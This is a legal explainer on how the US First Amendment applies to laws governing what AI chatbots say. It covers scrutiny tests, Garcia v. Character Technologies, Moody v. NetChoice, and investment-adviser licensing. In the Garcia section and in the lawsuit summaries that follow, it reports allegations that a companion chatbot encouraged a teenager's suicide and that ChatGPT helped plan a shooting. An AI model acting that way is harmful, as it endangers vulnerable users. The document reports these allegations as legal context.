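# Free speech limits on regulating what AI systems say to users

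## How US free speech law tests a regulation

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Companies can invoke it as well as individuals, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to do so. Some AI laws concern a system's output, meaning the text, images or audio it produces for a user. An output mandate is a legal rule that requires, forbids or conditions what the output says. Other laws instead require the developer to publish information about how it built the system.

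Judges classify AI laws by asking the same questions they would ask about a billboard ordinance or a drug advertisement. The answers determine the level of scrutiny, which is how strong a justification the government must offer. A requirement's chance of being upheld can vary greatly with the level a judge picks, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026).

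### What the First Amendment restrains

The First Amendment limits government. Its text names only Congress, but courts also apply it to states, towns and cities through the Fourteenth Amendment. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse questions about medicines does not violate the Constitution, because the Constitution does not oblige private firms to speak. If a state orders the same refusal, the company can sue.

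The First Amendment also protects the choice to stay silent. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a case about what a counsellor may tell her clients, the Supreme Court wrote that no official may force people to speak or silence them, an idea it took from a 1943 decision on compulsory flag salutes. A compelled disclosure is a legal duty to state something the speaker would not otherwise state. Such duties often look harmless because they add information and suppress none, but *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap* (Branum, 2025), a guide for legislators, warns that transparency rules can raise First Amendment problems when government imposes them.

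The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024) that a restriction on AI can raise serious free speech issues if it affects human speakers or the humans who read, watch or listen.

### The sorting questions

A court first asks whether the law affects speech. A limit on how much water a data centre may draw does not, so a free speech claim against it would fail. A medium does not lose First Amendment protection just because its technology is new. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case about age checks on pornographic websites, the Supreme Court repeated its earlier statement that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" when a new medium appears.

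Some speech has little or no protection. *Paxton* lists obscenity, defamation (false statements that damage someone's reputation), fraud, incitement (urging people to imminent lawless action) and speech integral to criminal conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband. In other cases, the Court has treated true threats (serious expressions of an intent to commit violence) the same way. Government may generally ban speech in these categories, whether or not AI is used. Even FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, an advocacy group's criticism of new AI legislation, accepts that fraud and defamation remain punishable when committed with an AI tool.

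Legislatures cannot easily add to the list of unprotected categories of speech, which rest on long historical practice. Finding that another kind of speech does harm is not enough. California, for example, banned the sale of violent video games to minors, in wording modelled on obscenity law, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2011 because speech about violence is not obscene. A statute against "harmful" AI output would meet the same objection wherever the harm it describes falls outside the existing categories. The government also may not take sides within a category. The Court has applied its strictest test to an ordinance that punished only some "fighting words", chosen by their viewpoint.

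For protected speech, the most important question is usually whether the rule is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Gilbert, Arizona, set different rules for outdoor signs depending on their content. An ideological sign could measure up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. A political sign could measure up to 32 square feet on some land, but only around an election. A sign directing people to a non-profit group's event could measure up to six square feet and stay up from 12 hours before the event until one hour after it. A small church with no building of its own put up signs each Saturday with the time and place of its Sunday service, and the town cited it twice.

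In *Reed*, the appeals court had upheld the town's sign code because the town did not object to anyone's message. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that the code was content-based on its face, regardless of the town's innocent motive, because an official had to know what a sign said to know which rule governed it. The Court added that a law can define speech by its function or purpose and still be content-based, and that the same rule applies to a neutrally worded law if the government adopted it because it disagreed with a message. Most output mandates are written in terms of subject or function, so *Reed* is a difficult precedent for the states that defend them.

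A viewpoint-based rule is a content-based rule that allows speech on one side of a question and forbids speech on the other. For example, a ban on all signs about an election is content-based but not viewpoint-based, while a ban on signs that criticise the mayor is viewpoint-based. Courts almost never uphold viewpoint-based rules.

Two further questions can determine whether a law faces an easier test. One is whether the speech is commercial. The core of this category is speech that proposes a commercial transaction, such as an advertisement. Speech is not commercial merely because it is sold, so novels sold for profit still get full protection. Courts disagree about how far the category extends beyond advertising, and some include speech that helps people decide what to buy without proposing a sale.

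The other question is whether the law burdens speech only incidentally, as a by-product of regulating something else. *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) is the standard example. A protester burned his draft card, violating a federal law against destroying the cards. The law protected these government documents regardless of why someone destroyed them, so the Court reviewed it leniently. An ordinance against outdoor fires also burdens speech only incidentally when it is applied to someone burning a flag.

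The boundary of this exception is disputed. In *Paxton*, Texas required pornographic websites to verify that visitors were adults. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see such material and adults have no right to avoid showing their age, so the burden on adults was incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, said the law regulated speech directly and that its application depended on how much sexual content a site carried. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), notes that the Court has sometimes applied the middle test to incidental burdens and sometimes something close to the easiest. A state defending an AI law will often want to argue that the law regulates a product or a service and affects speech only incidentally. *Chiles* makes that argument harder, because the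 exception now covers only speech bound up with separate unlawful conduct, or expressive conduct that the state restricts for reasons unrelated to its message.

### The three tests

Strict scrutiny applies to content-based rules on fully protected speech. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest, that the rule is narrowly tailored to that interest, and that no less restrictive means would achieve it. Gilbert's sign rules were not narrowly tailored. The town said it wanted attractive streets and safe traffic, but it let larger and longer-lasting signs stand beside the ones it restricted, and it had no evidence that directions to a church distract drivers more than an election poster does.

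Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny. The Court in *Paxton* counted only one free speech case in which it had held that a law triggered strict scrutiny and satisfied it. That case was *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), on support for foreign terrorist organisations, where the justices deferred to the executive on national security. A 2015 decision on fundraising by candidates for judicial office comes close, but only four of the five justices in the majority thought strict scrutiny applied. The *Paxton* majority wrote that the test works only if it is "fatal in fact" outside extraordinary circumstances. The dissenters thought the test was more flexible and that the Texas age check might well have passed it.

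Intermediate scrutiny comes in two versions. For content-neutral laws and incidental burdens, the law must advance an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. For restrictions on commercial speech, courts use the test from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission of New York* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising by electric utilities. It has four steps:

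1. The speech must concern lawful activity and must not mislead. If it fails here, the government may ban it.
2. The government's interest must be substantial.
3. The rule must directly advance that interest.
4. The rule must be no more extensive than necessary to serve it.

Results under this middle test are mixed. Sokhansanj and Arnold say that laws can survive *Central Hudson* but still class it as heightened review. The political scientist David Schultz (2009) credits it with ending numerous laws on commercial speech, which is why American doctors and lawyers may now advertise. Certain compelled disclosures in commercial speech get an even gentler test, named after *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), if they are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

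Two cases about laws meant to keep children from online pornography show how much the choice between strict and intermediate scrutiny matters. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that a federal law probably failed strict scrutiny because the government had not shown that filtering software on home computers would protect children less effectively. In 2025 the challengers in *Paxton* made the same argument about filters, but it failed because intermediate scrutiny does not require a state to choose the least restrictive method, even if another would work equally well or better.

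Every law must at least pass rational-basis review, which requires only a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose. A court will uphold the law if "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" could justify it, and laws very seldom fail this test. Courts apply it to bans on unprotected speech and to ordinary economic and safety rules that burden no speech.

### What a lawsuit decides

A challenger can attack a whole law, which is called a facial challenge, or only its application to one party. Under the standard the Court repeated in *Paxton*, a facial challenge in a free speech case succeeds only if the challenger shows that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantially disproportionate to its lawful ones. The websites in *Paxton* complained that the Texas law might force them to check ages even for their innocent pages. The Court replied that they had not tried to show how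 many sites would separate those pages from the others if they could.

In the second kind, an as-applied challenge, the challenger seeks a narrower ruling and often wins more easily. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the state had prosecuted Paul Cohen for disturbing the peace because he wore a jacket with a vulgar anti-draft slogan in a courthouse corridor. After the ruling, California could not punish Cohen for the slogan but could still enforce the law against brawlers. An AI company that wins an as-applied challenge protects its own product, but the statute remains in force.

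Most rulings on technology laws so far have come early in the case. A company sues before the state has enforced the law against anyone, and asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks the law while the case proceeds. The judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, what harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and where the public interest lies. A challenger with a good case can therefore still lose the motion. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law that requires age checks and parental consent on social media, and Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025) reported that no justice dissented. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, concurring in *NetChoice, LLC v. Fitch* (2025), wrote that the law probably violated the First Amendment, but he voted against the challengers because they had not shown that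 the balance of harms favoured them.

The church in Gilbert lost its motion for a preliminary injunction and its 2009 appeal, but won outright in 2015. An order granting a preliminary injunction is equally provisional, because the judge is making a prediction about the law from early and often limited facts.

### Four kinds of AI mandate

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen an adult can take in a day, and the chatbot answers that the limit without a doctor's advice is 1,200 milligrams. A state could regulate such answers in four ways.

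If a state bans chatbots from stating drug doses, the rule is content-based under *Reed* because it depends on the answer's topic, even if the legislature sincerely wants to prevent overdoses. A rule that lets a chatbot warn against exceeding the dose on the packet, but bars it from saying that a higher dose can be safe, looks viewpoint-based. The categories of unprotected speech give the state little help, even against wrong answers, because fraud requires knowing deception, not an honest mistake about a dose. The state's better argument is that fitting a dose to a patient is medical practice, which it licenses.

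The state could require every answer about medicines to include a sentence telling the user to ask a pharmacist. The user would still get the information, but the state would have written part of the reply. Courts usually treat a law that prescribes a particular statement as content-based, because it dictates what the speaker says. The state could argue that the answer is commercial speech, which faces a less demanding test. That argument is weak for a plain fact about ibuprofen, but more plausible if the chatbot also recommends a shop's own brand with a link to buy it.

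A label leaves the AI system's answer unchanged and adds a notice beside it, perhaps that a machine produced the text and that it may contain errors. American companies have long had similar duties, such as labeling food and disclosing risks in drug advertisements. Those duties compel speech, but that alone does not make them unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Commercial Disclosure Requirements under the First Amendment* (2019). Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are warier of notices that suggest a product is harmful than of notices that explain how it works, though they add that no formal rule makes this distinction.

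Last, the state could require developers to publish documents about the model. California's Assembly Bill 2013 makes developers post a summary of their training data, while the state's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose risks. Such a requirement is a compelled disclosure but not an output mandate, because the person asking about ibuprofen would see the same answer. Courts have not settled whether the disclosure counts as commercial speech.

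One statute can impose several of these duties, and a court can judge each separately. The Texas law in *Paxton* required websites to check users' ages and display health warnings. The district court held both requirements unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reviewed only the age checks and upheld them.

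## Whether AI output counts as speech, and whose speech it is

Courts rarely spend long on whether a law affects speech when it regulates signs, pamphlets or a counsellor's advice, because these are plainly speech. Chatbots make the question harder because their output has no obvious speaker. When a chatbot answers a question about ibuprofen, for example, the developer has never seen the answer, the user only asked for it, and the program has no constitutional rights. A company that challenges an output mandate therefore has to show both that the words are speech and that the law infringes a right held by some person or firm.

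### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal district court in Florida was the first court to face the question, according to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026). Megan Garcia had sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before anyone had gathered evidence, so she had to assume that the facts in Garcia's complaint were true. Garcia later gave a Senate subcommittee a copy of the judge's order (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia, 2025).

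Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users chat with characters that imitate celebrities, fictional people or professionals. Sewell downloaded it in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the exchanges were romantic and sexual. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of them. He quit his basketball team and did worse at school, and a therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. His parents took his phone away in February 2024. Five days later he found it and asked the character what it would say if he could come home right now. It urged him to, and he took his own life moments later. Garcia sued that October, as Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) reported. The defendants were the company,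 its two founders, and Google, which had employed the founders before and after their time at Character Technologies and held a licence to the technology.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. Its motion, described in AEI's *free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors*, relied on a long line of cases dismissing negligence and product liability suits over harmful media, including some about suicides. The company also said that a win for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive the chatbots' speech. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman explains why defendants would emphasize users' rights. A company that relies on those rights need not say whether it published the words itself, so it can still deny being the publisher if sued for defamation.

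In her May 2025 order, Conway agreed with Character Technologies on the preliminary point that it could defend its users' right to receive the output. Litigants usually cannot assert other people's rights, but the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men whom the law barred from buying beer. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position.

The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, and chats with them to conversations on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. Conway replied that the company had to explain how a chatbot resembles those media and had not done so. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program that generates a chatbot's text.)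 In her account, speech is expressive and communicates ideas. At that stage, she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

Conway declined to end the case before there was any evidence on the ground that chatbot output is speech, and she could have changed her mind later. She did not rule that chatbot output is not speech, although commentators sometimes describe her decision that way.

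Conway dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The rest went forward, including claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment, and claims that Google was liable as a component maker and for aiding and abetting.

Conway limited the product liability claims to defects in the app, as opposed to ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check could be such a defect. This distinction is hard to draw, though it might appeal to a legislature that wants to regulate chatbots without regulating what they say. Her examples of design features included the characters' human mannerisms, such as saying "Uhm", which is part of the output. Goldman calls the distinction nonsensical, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

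The parties later settled, and Lyons notes that the case ended without a definitive answer. A district judge's order does not bind other judges in any event.

AI companies have kept raising the First Amendment as a defence. Stanger and Schneier (2026) report in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* that OpenAI did so in answer to a suit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide. OpenAI also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiff, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, responds that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

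### What *Moody* decided, and what Justice Barrett asked

Conway's main guide was a concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court vacated both lower-court judgments because those courts had not properly analysed the facial challenges, so it did not finally decide whether either law was valid. A majority nonetheless explained how the First Amendment applies to a curated feed. It said that choosing which of other people's words to include in a compilation, and how to arrange them, is expression. The Court had already said so about newspapers, cable operators and parades, and it saw no reason to treat a platform's moderated feed differently. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) concedes that this part of the opinion was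 not strictly necessary to the result. He adds that lower courts will find it hard to ignore because the Court wrote it to guide them.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but also wrote separately about algorithms. If a platform's owners build an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, she wrote, it carries out a choice that people made, and the First Amendment protects that choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She was also unsure about owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a large language model decide what is hateful. She did not say whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice in that case.

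Conway thought that Character.AI's output looked more like Barrett's last example. The comparison is loose, because a chatbot's reply consists of words, while Barrett was writing about the removal of other people's posts. Removal is an act, and courts sometimes have to ask whether an act expresses anything. Goldman calls the concurrence "a slender reed" because it is not the law, and Barthold complains that some judges have treated Barrett's questions as conclusions. His other examples are a North Carolina state court and the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, which in 2025 decided an earlier challenge to a California law on social media feeds.

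### The feed as a mirror

That California law, SB 976, led to another ruling in August 2026. It bars platforms from sending minors "addictive feeds", meaning streams built from a user's past behaviour, unless a parent consents. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked for a preliminary injunction, arguing from *Moody* that curating a feed is protected expression. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August, finding that they were unlikely to succeed on that claim. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his reasoning.

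Davila accepted that moderation can be expressive, since a platform that bars self-harm content has made a value judgment. He thought personalisation was different, because an algorithm shows someone cat videos when it predicts that the person will watch them, even if the platform's executives have no opinion about cats. Such a feed, he wrote, is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The *Moody* majority had left room for this distinction by saying it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to how users behave online.

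Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes the ruling as incoherent because it protects a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. The criticism has some force, since moderation and ranking both determine what a reader sees. A bookseller who puts thrillers in the window because they sell is still making an editorial choice.

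If other courts follow Davila, his distinction could split a chatbot's behaviour into two categories. A refusal to explain how to make a weapon carries out a policy that the developer deliberately adopted, so it resembles moderation. A companion character that returns a lonely user's affection because affection keeps people chatting looks more like the mirror. But a feed only selects and orders posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot composes new sentences, and Davila did not have to decide whether composing them is expression.

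### The developer as speaker

The most direct argument for protection is that the output is the developer's speech. Developers choose the training data, from which the model learns patterns of language and the assumptions in the text. They then tune the model by rewarding some kinds of answer and discouraging others. Many also write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before it receives the user's question. Barthold calls these editorial choices and says they are as expressive as a newspaper editor's. His best example is Google's image generator, which drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. People blamed Google, and Google changed the system. Neither reaction would make much sense unless the pictures expressed something Google controlled.

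The example works better for general policies than for a single answer. Google may have chosen to favour diverse images, but nobody there chose to generate an image of a Black Nazi. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, makes this argument in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). He says that developers set rough parameters and then the chatbot is "on its own", unlike an algorithm that a programmer writes to serve a specific speech objective.

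Barthold replies with two examples. Jackson Pollock could not know where every drop of paint would land, yet his paintings are protected. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a Boston parade even though they let in almost everyone and imposed no single theme. Both examples are weaker than they look. Pollock saw each canvas before he showed it, whereas a developer never sees most of its chatbot's replies. The marchers in *Hurley* were people with messages of their own, which the organisers combined. Still, the examples show that a speaker need not plan every detail, and a court could reasonably extend them to a company that has shaped a model's general character.

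A company that claims AI output as its own speech also becomes an obvious defendant when someone sues for defamation over a false statement in that output. In July 2026 a Delaware court let the activist Robby Starbuck take his suit over Google's AI products to discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, according to Wulfsohn (2026), in *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google*. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported that a federal court allowed another such claim in September. Plaintiffs in these cases need the output to be a statement for which the company is responsible, the position that Character Technologies avoided taking in *Garcia*.

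Stanger and Schneier accuse the companies of claiming speech rights in AI output while disclaiming responsibility for it. In the same court filing, OpenAI invokes the First Amendment and says it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy. Elon Musk's xAI told a federal court in Colorado in 2026 that every choice in building its chatbot Grok is expressive and that Grok's outputs are protected speech. A year earlier, when Grok praised Hitler, the company had attributed the posts to a code update independent of the model. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a publisher can have rights in a book and still disclaim its errors. But a judge may be less willing to find that an output reflects a company's expressive choice if the company has publicly disowned it.

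### The user as speaker

In a brief asking Conway to allow an immediate appeal, FIRE (2025) argued that she had overlooked both the developer and the user. FIRE calls the output collaborative and says it carries some of the user's expression too, because users steer a model through repeated prompts until it produces what they want.

This argument is strongest when someone uses a chatbot as a writing tool. If a woman asks for a letter opposing a new road, corrects the draft twice and sends it to her council, she is speaking, and a law forbidding chatbots to write about roads would burden her speech. Courts have protected the making of speech as well as the finished product. FIRE cites a Ninth Circuit decision that found no precedent for treating the process of writing or painting differently from the resulting essay or picture.

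The person asking about ibuprofen, by contrast, contributes only a question, and the answer tells her something she did not know. It is hard to call that answer her own speech, and most everyday queries resemble hers. Role play falls somewhere between the two cases. Sewell wrote half of a continuing story, which on FIRE's account would make him a co-author, but Garcia's complaint was about the half the chatbot wrote.

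The user's claim has an advantage over the developer's because it does not depend on a company's intentions. It would also protect someone running a free model on a home computer, with no company involved in the conversation.

### The right to receive information

Many defenders of AI output put more weight on the audience's rights than on those of a program's creators. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson accept that creators' rights may protect a program's output, but think users' rights to listen and to speak probably matter more. Barthold argues in the same order and collects the precedents.

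His closest precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law required the Post Office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, who had been sent an issue of the *Peking Review*, challenged the card requirement. The Supreme Court struck it down because it limited the addressee's rights, and did not need to decide whether the publisher in Beijing had any rights. In 1976, the Court struck down a ban on pharmacies advertising drug prices, partly because consumers had a right to the information. *Smith v. California* (1959) helps to answer the objection that a state may regulate the source and leave readers free to read whatever remains. Los Angeles had made booksellers liable for any obscene book on their shelves, even if they did not know its contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers would stock fewer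 books to protect themselves, and that the public would lose access to lawful ones.

On this view, the person asking about ibuprofen has a right to the answer whether or not anyone meant to say it. Lyons gives similar examples, such as a tenant who asks a chatbot about her legal rights.

One difficulty with relying on listeners' rights is that every author in these cases was human, even if the decisions did not rest on the author's rights. Another is that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as following from someone else's right to speak. Barthold admits this but cites other passages in which the Court valued the right to hear for its own sake. He also concedes that a 1972 case is at best a draw for listeners. The Court recognised that American academics had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist in person, but it let the government keep him out of the country.

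The argument could also cover too much. People learn from thermometers and petrol gauges, and nobody thinks that a rule on their accuracy raises a free speech problem. Barthold would distinguish devices that display information incidentally, such as a coffee maker with a clock, from a chatbot, whose whole function is to talk. That distinction seems right for a general chatbot, but it helps less with a program whose output nobody weighs, like the one that generated automated trading signals in *CFTC v. Vartuli*.

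Not every listener is an adult weighing evidence. Goldman sharply criticizes Conway's order, yet he is uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive speech when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and used it to harm himself. Bergman told Bloomberg Government that a child's supposed right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator" is repugnant to everything the First Amendment stands for. That objection might justify special rules for minors, but it gives little reason to restrict what an AI system tells an adult with a headache.

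### Whether speech needs a human speaker

The law professor Peter Salib rejects all of these claims. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), he argues that when a system generates text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. He says the developer does not intend the particular message and often could not have predicted it, while the user requests the message rather than stating it. Bergman makes a similar point, calling the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation". Stanger and Schneier reach a similar conclusion from the principle that rights belong to human beings, who must answer for the machines they build.

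When someone acts without words, such as by burning a flag, courts ask whether the person intended to convey a message and whether onlookers would probably understand it. Garcia's lawyers argued that a chatbot fails this test because it intends nothing. Conway agreed with the defendants that the intent requirement comes from cases about conduct. But she inferred from those cases that speech, too, must be expressive, which gave Garcia much of what she wanted.

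Lyons thinks it would be strange to protect a silent armband but not an actual sentence. The comparison gives him limited support, because a person who wears an armband means something by it, and Salib's objection is that AI output has no such intention behind it. Lyons argues more persuasively from precedent that courts have never made human authorship a condition of protection, and that they protect corporate speech, anonymous speech and computer code. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court protected violent video games, whose events depend on what the player does.

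Opponents can answer that people wrote the code and scripted the characters in the games. None of these cases involved fluent text that no person had composed, so they do not settle the question. Barthold would ask only whether there is some human choice "somewhere along the chain" and whether the end product is expressive. Almost any software involves such a choice, so the result would depend almost entirely on whether the end product is expressive.

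Part of the disagreement is about whether companies should pay damages for harmful information, which is a separate question from whether that information is speech. Volokh told Bloomberg Government that a chatbot's emotional pull does not set it apart from literature, and that he would not let a jury decide whether *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide too favourably. The law professor Mary Anne Franks answered that calling something speech does not make it protected, because it may also be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation. By her reasoning, a court could treat chatbot output as speech and still restrict the worst of it.

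For ordinary questions and answers, the listener's claim looks the strongest of the three. A court can accept it without finding what a developer intended, and Conway has accepted that a company may raise it. But no Supreme Court decision applies it to text without a human author, so a judge who thinks the right to hear depends on a speaker could reject it.

### What turns on the answer

If a court held that AI output is not speech, a ban on stating drug doses would face only rational-basis review and would almost certainly pass. The same would apply to much less sympathetic laws, such as a rule that chatbots may recognise only two genders, an example Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology gave Bloomberg Government. FIRE says that government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell users, but this is somewhat overstated because users would keep their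 own rights. Someone who copied a chatbot's answer into a newsletter would be speaking, so a state could not punish her merely because a machine had produced the words, although it could stop the chatbot from giving that answer.

If AI output is speech, the dose ban is subject to strict scrutiny unless an exception applies. Lyons accepts that legislatures could still regulate chatbots with laws that pass the usual First Amendment tests.

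Whether AI output is speech, and whose, matters less when a law makes the company say something, such as the mandatory advice to ask a pharmacist. A court might hold that nobody speaks when the model works out the dose. But the legislature chose the message in the advice, and the company's engineers must deliberately build it into the system, so Salib's objection that no human intends the particular message would not apply. Even if everything else on the screen were unprotected, the company could claim compelled speech, because the state was forcing it to address its customers in words it had not chosen. The state would probably answer that the advice is a product warning, like the label on a ladder. The dispute would then be about what kinds of disclosure a government may require from a business.

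## Investment advice: when a recommendation can be licensed

Even if a chatbot's answers are speech, a government can argue that some of them amount to practising a licensed occupation. Courts considered that argument for investment advice long before chatbots existed, in cases about newsletters and trading software. A licensing law restricts who may give advice rather than what the advice says. But for the developer of an unlicensed chatbot, it works as an output mandate, because the developer must either register or stop the chatbot from giving the advice.

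### What the Advisers Act requires

Congress passed the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 in response to abuses that it blamed for the 1929 crash and the Great Depression. The Act defines an investment adviser as anyone in the business of advising others for compensation, "either directly or through publications or writings", on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. The definition also covers anyone who regularly issues reports on securities for compensation.

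Unless an exemption applies, an adviser must register with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or with a state if the firm is small. The SEC can revoke the registration of an adviser who commits certain crimes. Anyone who works as an adviser without a required registration risks an injunction and criminal penalties.

Advisers must keep records and must not defraud their clients. They also owe clients a fiduciary duty, so they must put clients' interests ahead of their own and disclose conflicts. The Act targets abuses such as scalping, in which an adviser buys a stock, recommends it, and sells once the recommendation has pushed up the price.

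The Act excludes publishers of any "bona fide" newspaper, news magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". It does not define those terms, and the court decided the leading case by interpreting them.

### The barred adviser who kept publishing

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm. Between 1974 and 1981 he was convicted of misappropriating a client's money, tampering with evidence to hide a fraud on a client and stealing from a bank, among other offences. In May 1981 the SEC revoked the firm's registration and barred Lowe from working with any adviser.

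He kept publishing newsletters. The main one had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers and carried advice on which stocks to buy, sell or hold. He promised two issues a month but published only eight in the next 15 months. He also advertised a telephone hotline for current information.

The SEC asked a court to stop Lowe from publishing his newsletters. It did not allege that they contained anything false, and it had no evidence that he traded in the stocks he discussed. The trial judge barred him from advising subscribers by telephone, by individual letter or in person, but let him keep publishing. The appeals court reversed the part of the ruling that let him publish, reasoning that stopping Lowe from selling stock recommendations was no different from stopping a disbarred lawyer from selling legal advice.

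The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Lowe without dissent in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The justices had taken the case to decide whether the First Amendment protected his newsletters, but the five-justice majority found that unnecessary. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the newsletters fell within the publisher's exclusion, so Lowe was not an investment adviser and the SEC's order was no basis for stopping him from publishing.

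Stevens read "bona fide" to mean genuine and to describe the publication, not the publisher, so Lowe's crimes did not matter. The newsletters were disinterested and on sale to anyone. They were also regular enough, despite missed issues, because nothing suggested that Lowe had timed them to market events.

Stevens reached this reading by asking what Congress had wanted to regulate. The Act refers to "clients", not subscribers, and its sponsors had described a personal and confidential relationship. He concluded that it applies to people who provide "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns", and that naming a particular stock does not make advice personal. He noted in a footnote that the SEC had not shown that Lowe controlled subscribers' money, made decisions for their accounts, or discussed investments with them individually. Lowe had not contested the ban on a hotline for personalised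 advice, so that ban stayed in place.

### Justice White's line

Justice Byron White, joined by two colleagues, agreed that Lowe should win but thought the majority had rewritten the statute. He saw no reason for the Act's definition to mention publications if the Act excluded everyone who advised only in print. Of the about 750 people and firms that registered in the Act's first year, 165 said they sold only uniform publications. He accused the majority of acting on a "thinly disguised conviction" that the Act was unconstitutional as the SEC had applied it.

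White therefore read the Act to cover Lowe and turned to the Constitution. He accepted that government may set qualifications for lawyers, even though their work consists almost entirely of words. But he argued that government cannot gain that power over any speaker just by calling him a professional. He wrote that if Congress declared editorial writers to be fiduciaries for their readers and required them to hold licences, the Court could surely strike the law down.

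White's distinction depended on the relationship between speaker and listener. In his view, someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand", and purports to exercise judgment for that client in light of the client's circumstances, is practising a profession. The professional's speech is incidental to that practice, much as the words of offer and acceptance are incidental to a contract, so a general licensing law for such people needs no First Amendment scrutiny. If the speaker is not exercising judgment for any particular person whose situation he knows, the same law restricts speaking or publishing, and the First Amendment applies.

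Lowe's newsletters were on the protected side of that line. White did not decide whether they were commercial speech, because the ban failed even the test for restricting commercial speech, which is easier for the government to meet. The ban suppressed honest advice along with dishonest advice out of fear that Lowe might mislead someone in future, even though the SEC could punish actual fraud. White would still have let the SEC enforce its fraud and reporting rules against newsletters, and stop unregistered people from selling personal advice.

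The concurrence does not bind lower courts, since only three justices supported it. But it is the only constitutional analysis in *Lowe*, because the majority avoided the question.

### Paid praise in a magazine

*Stock Market Magazine* had a circulation of about 15,000. Each issue carried seven or eight articles about individual companies, all flattering. Some came from the companies or from public relations firms they paid, and the companies often bought reprints or advertising. A 1933 law makes it illegal to publicise a security in return for payment from its issuer without disclosing the payment. The SEC sued under that law, and the trial judge, relying on *Lowe*, refused to issue an injunction.

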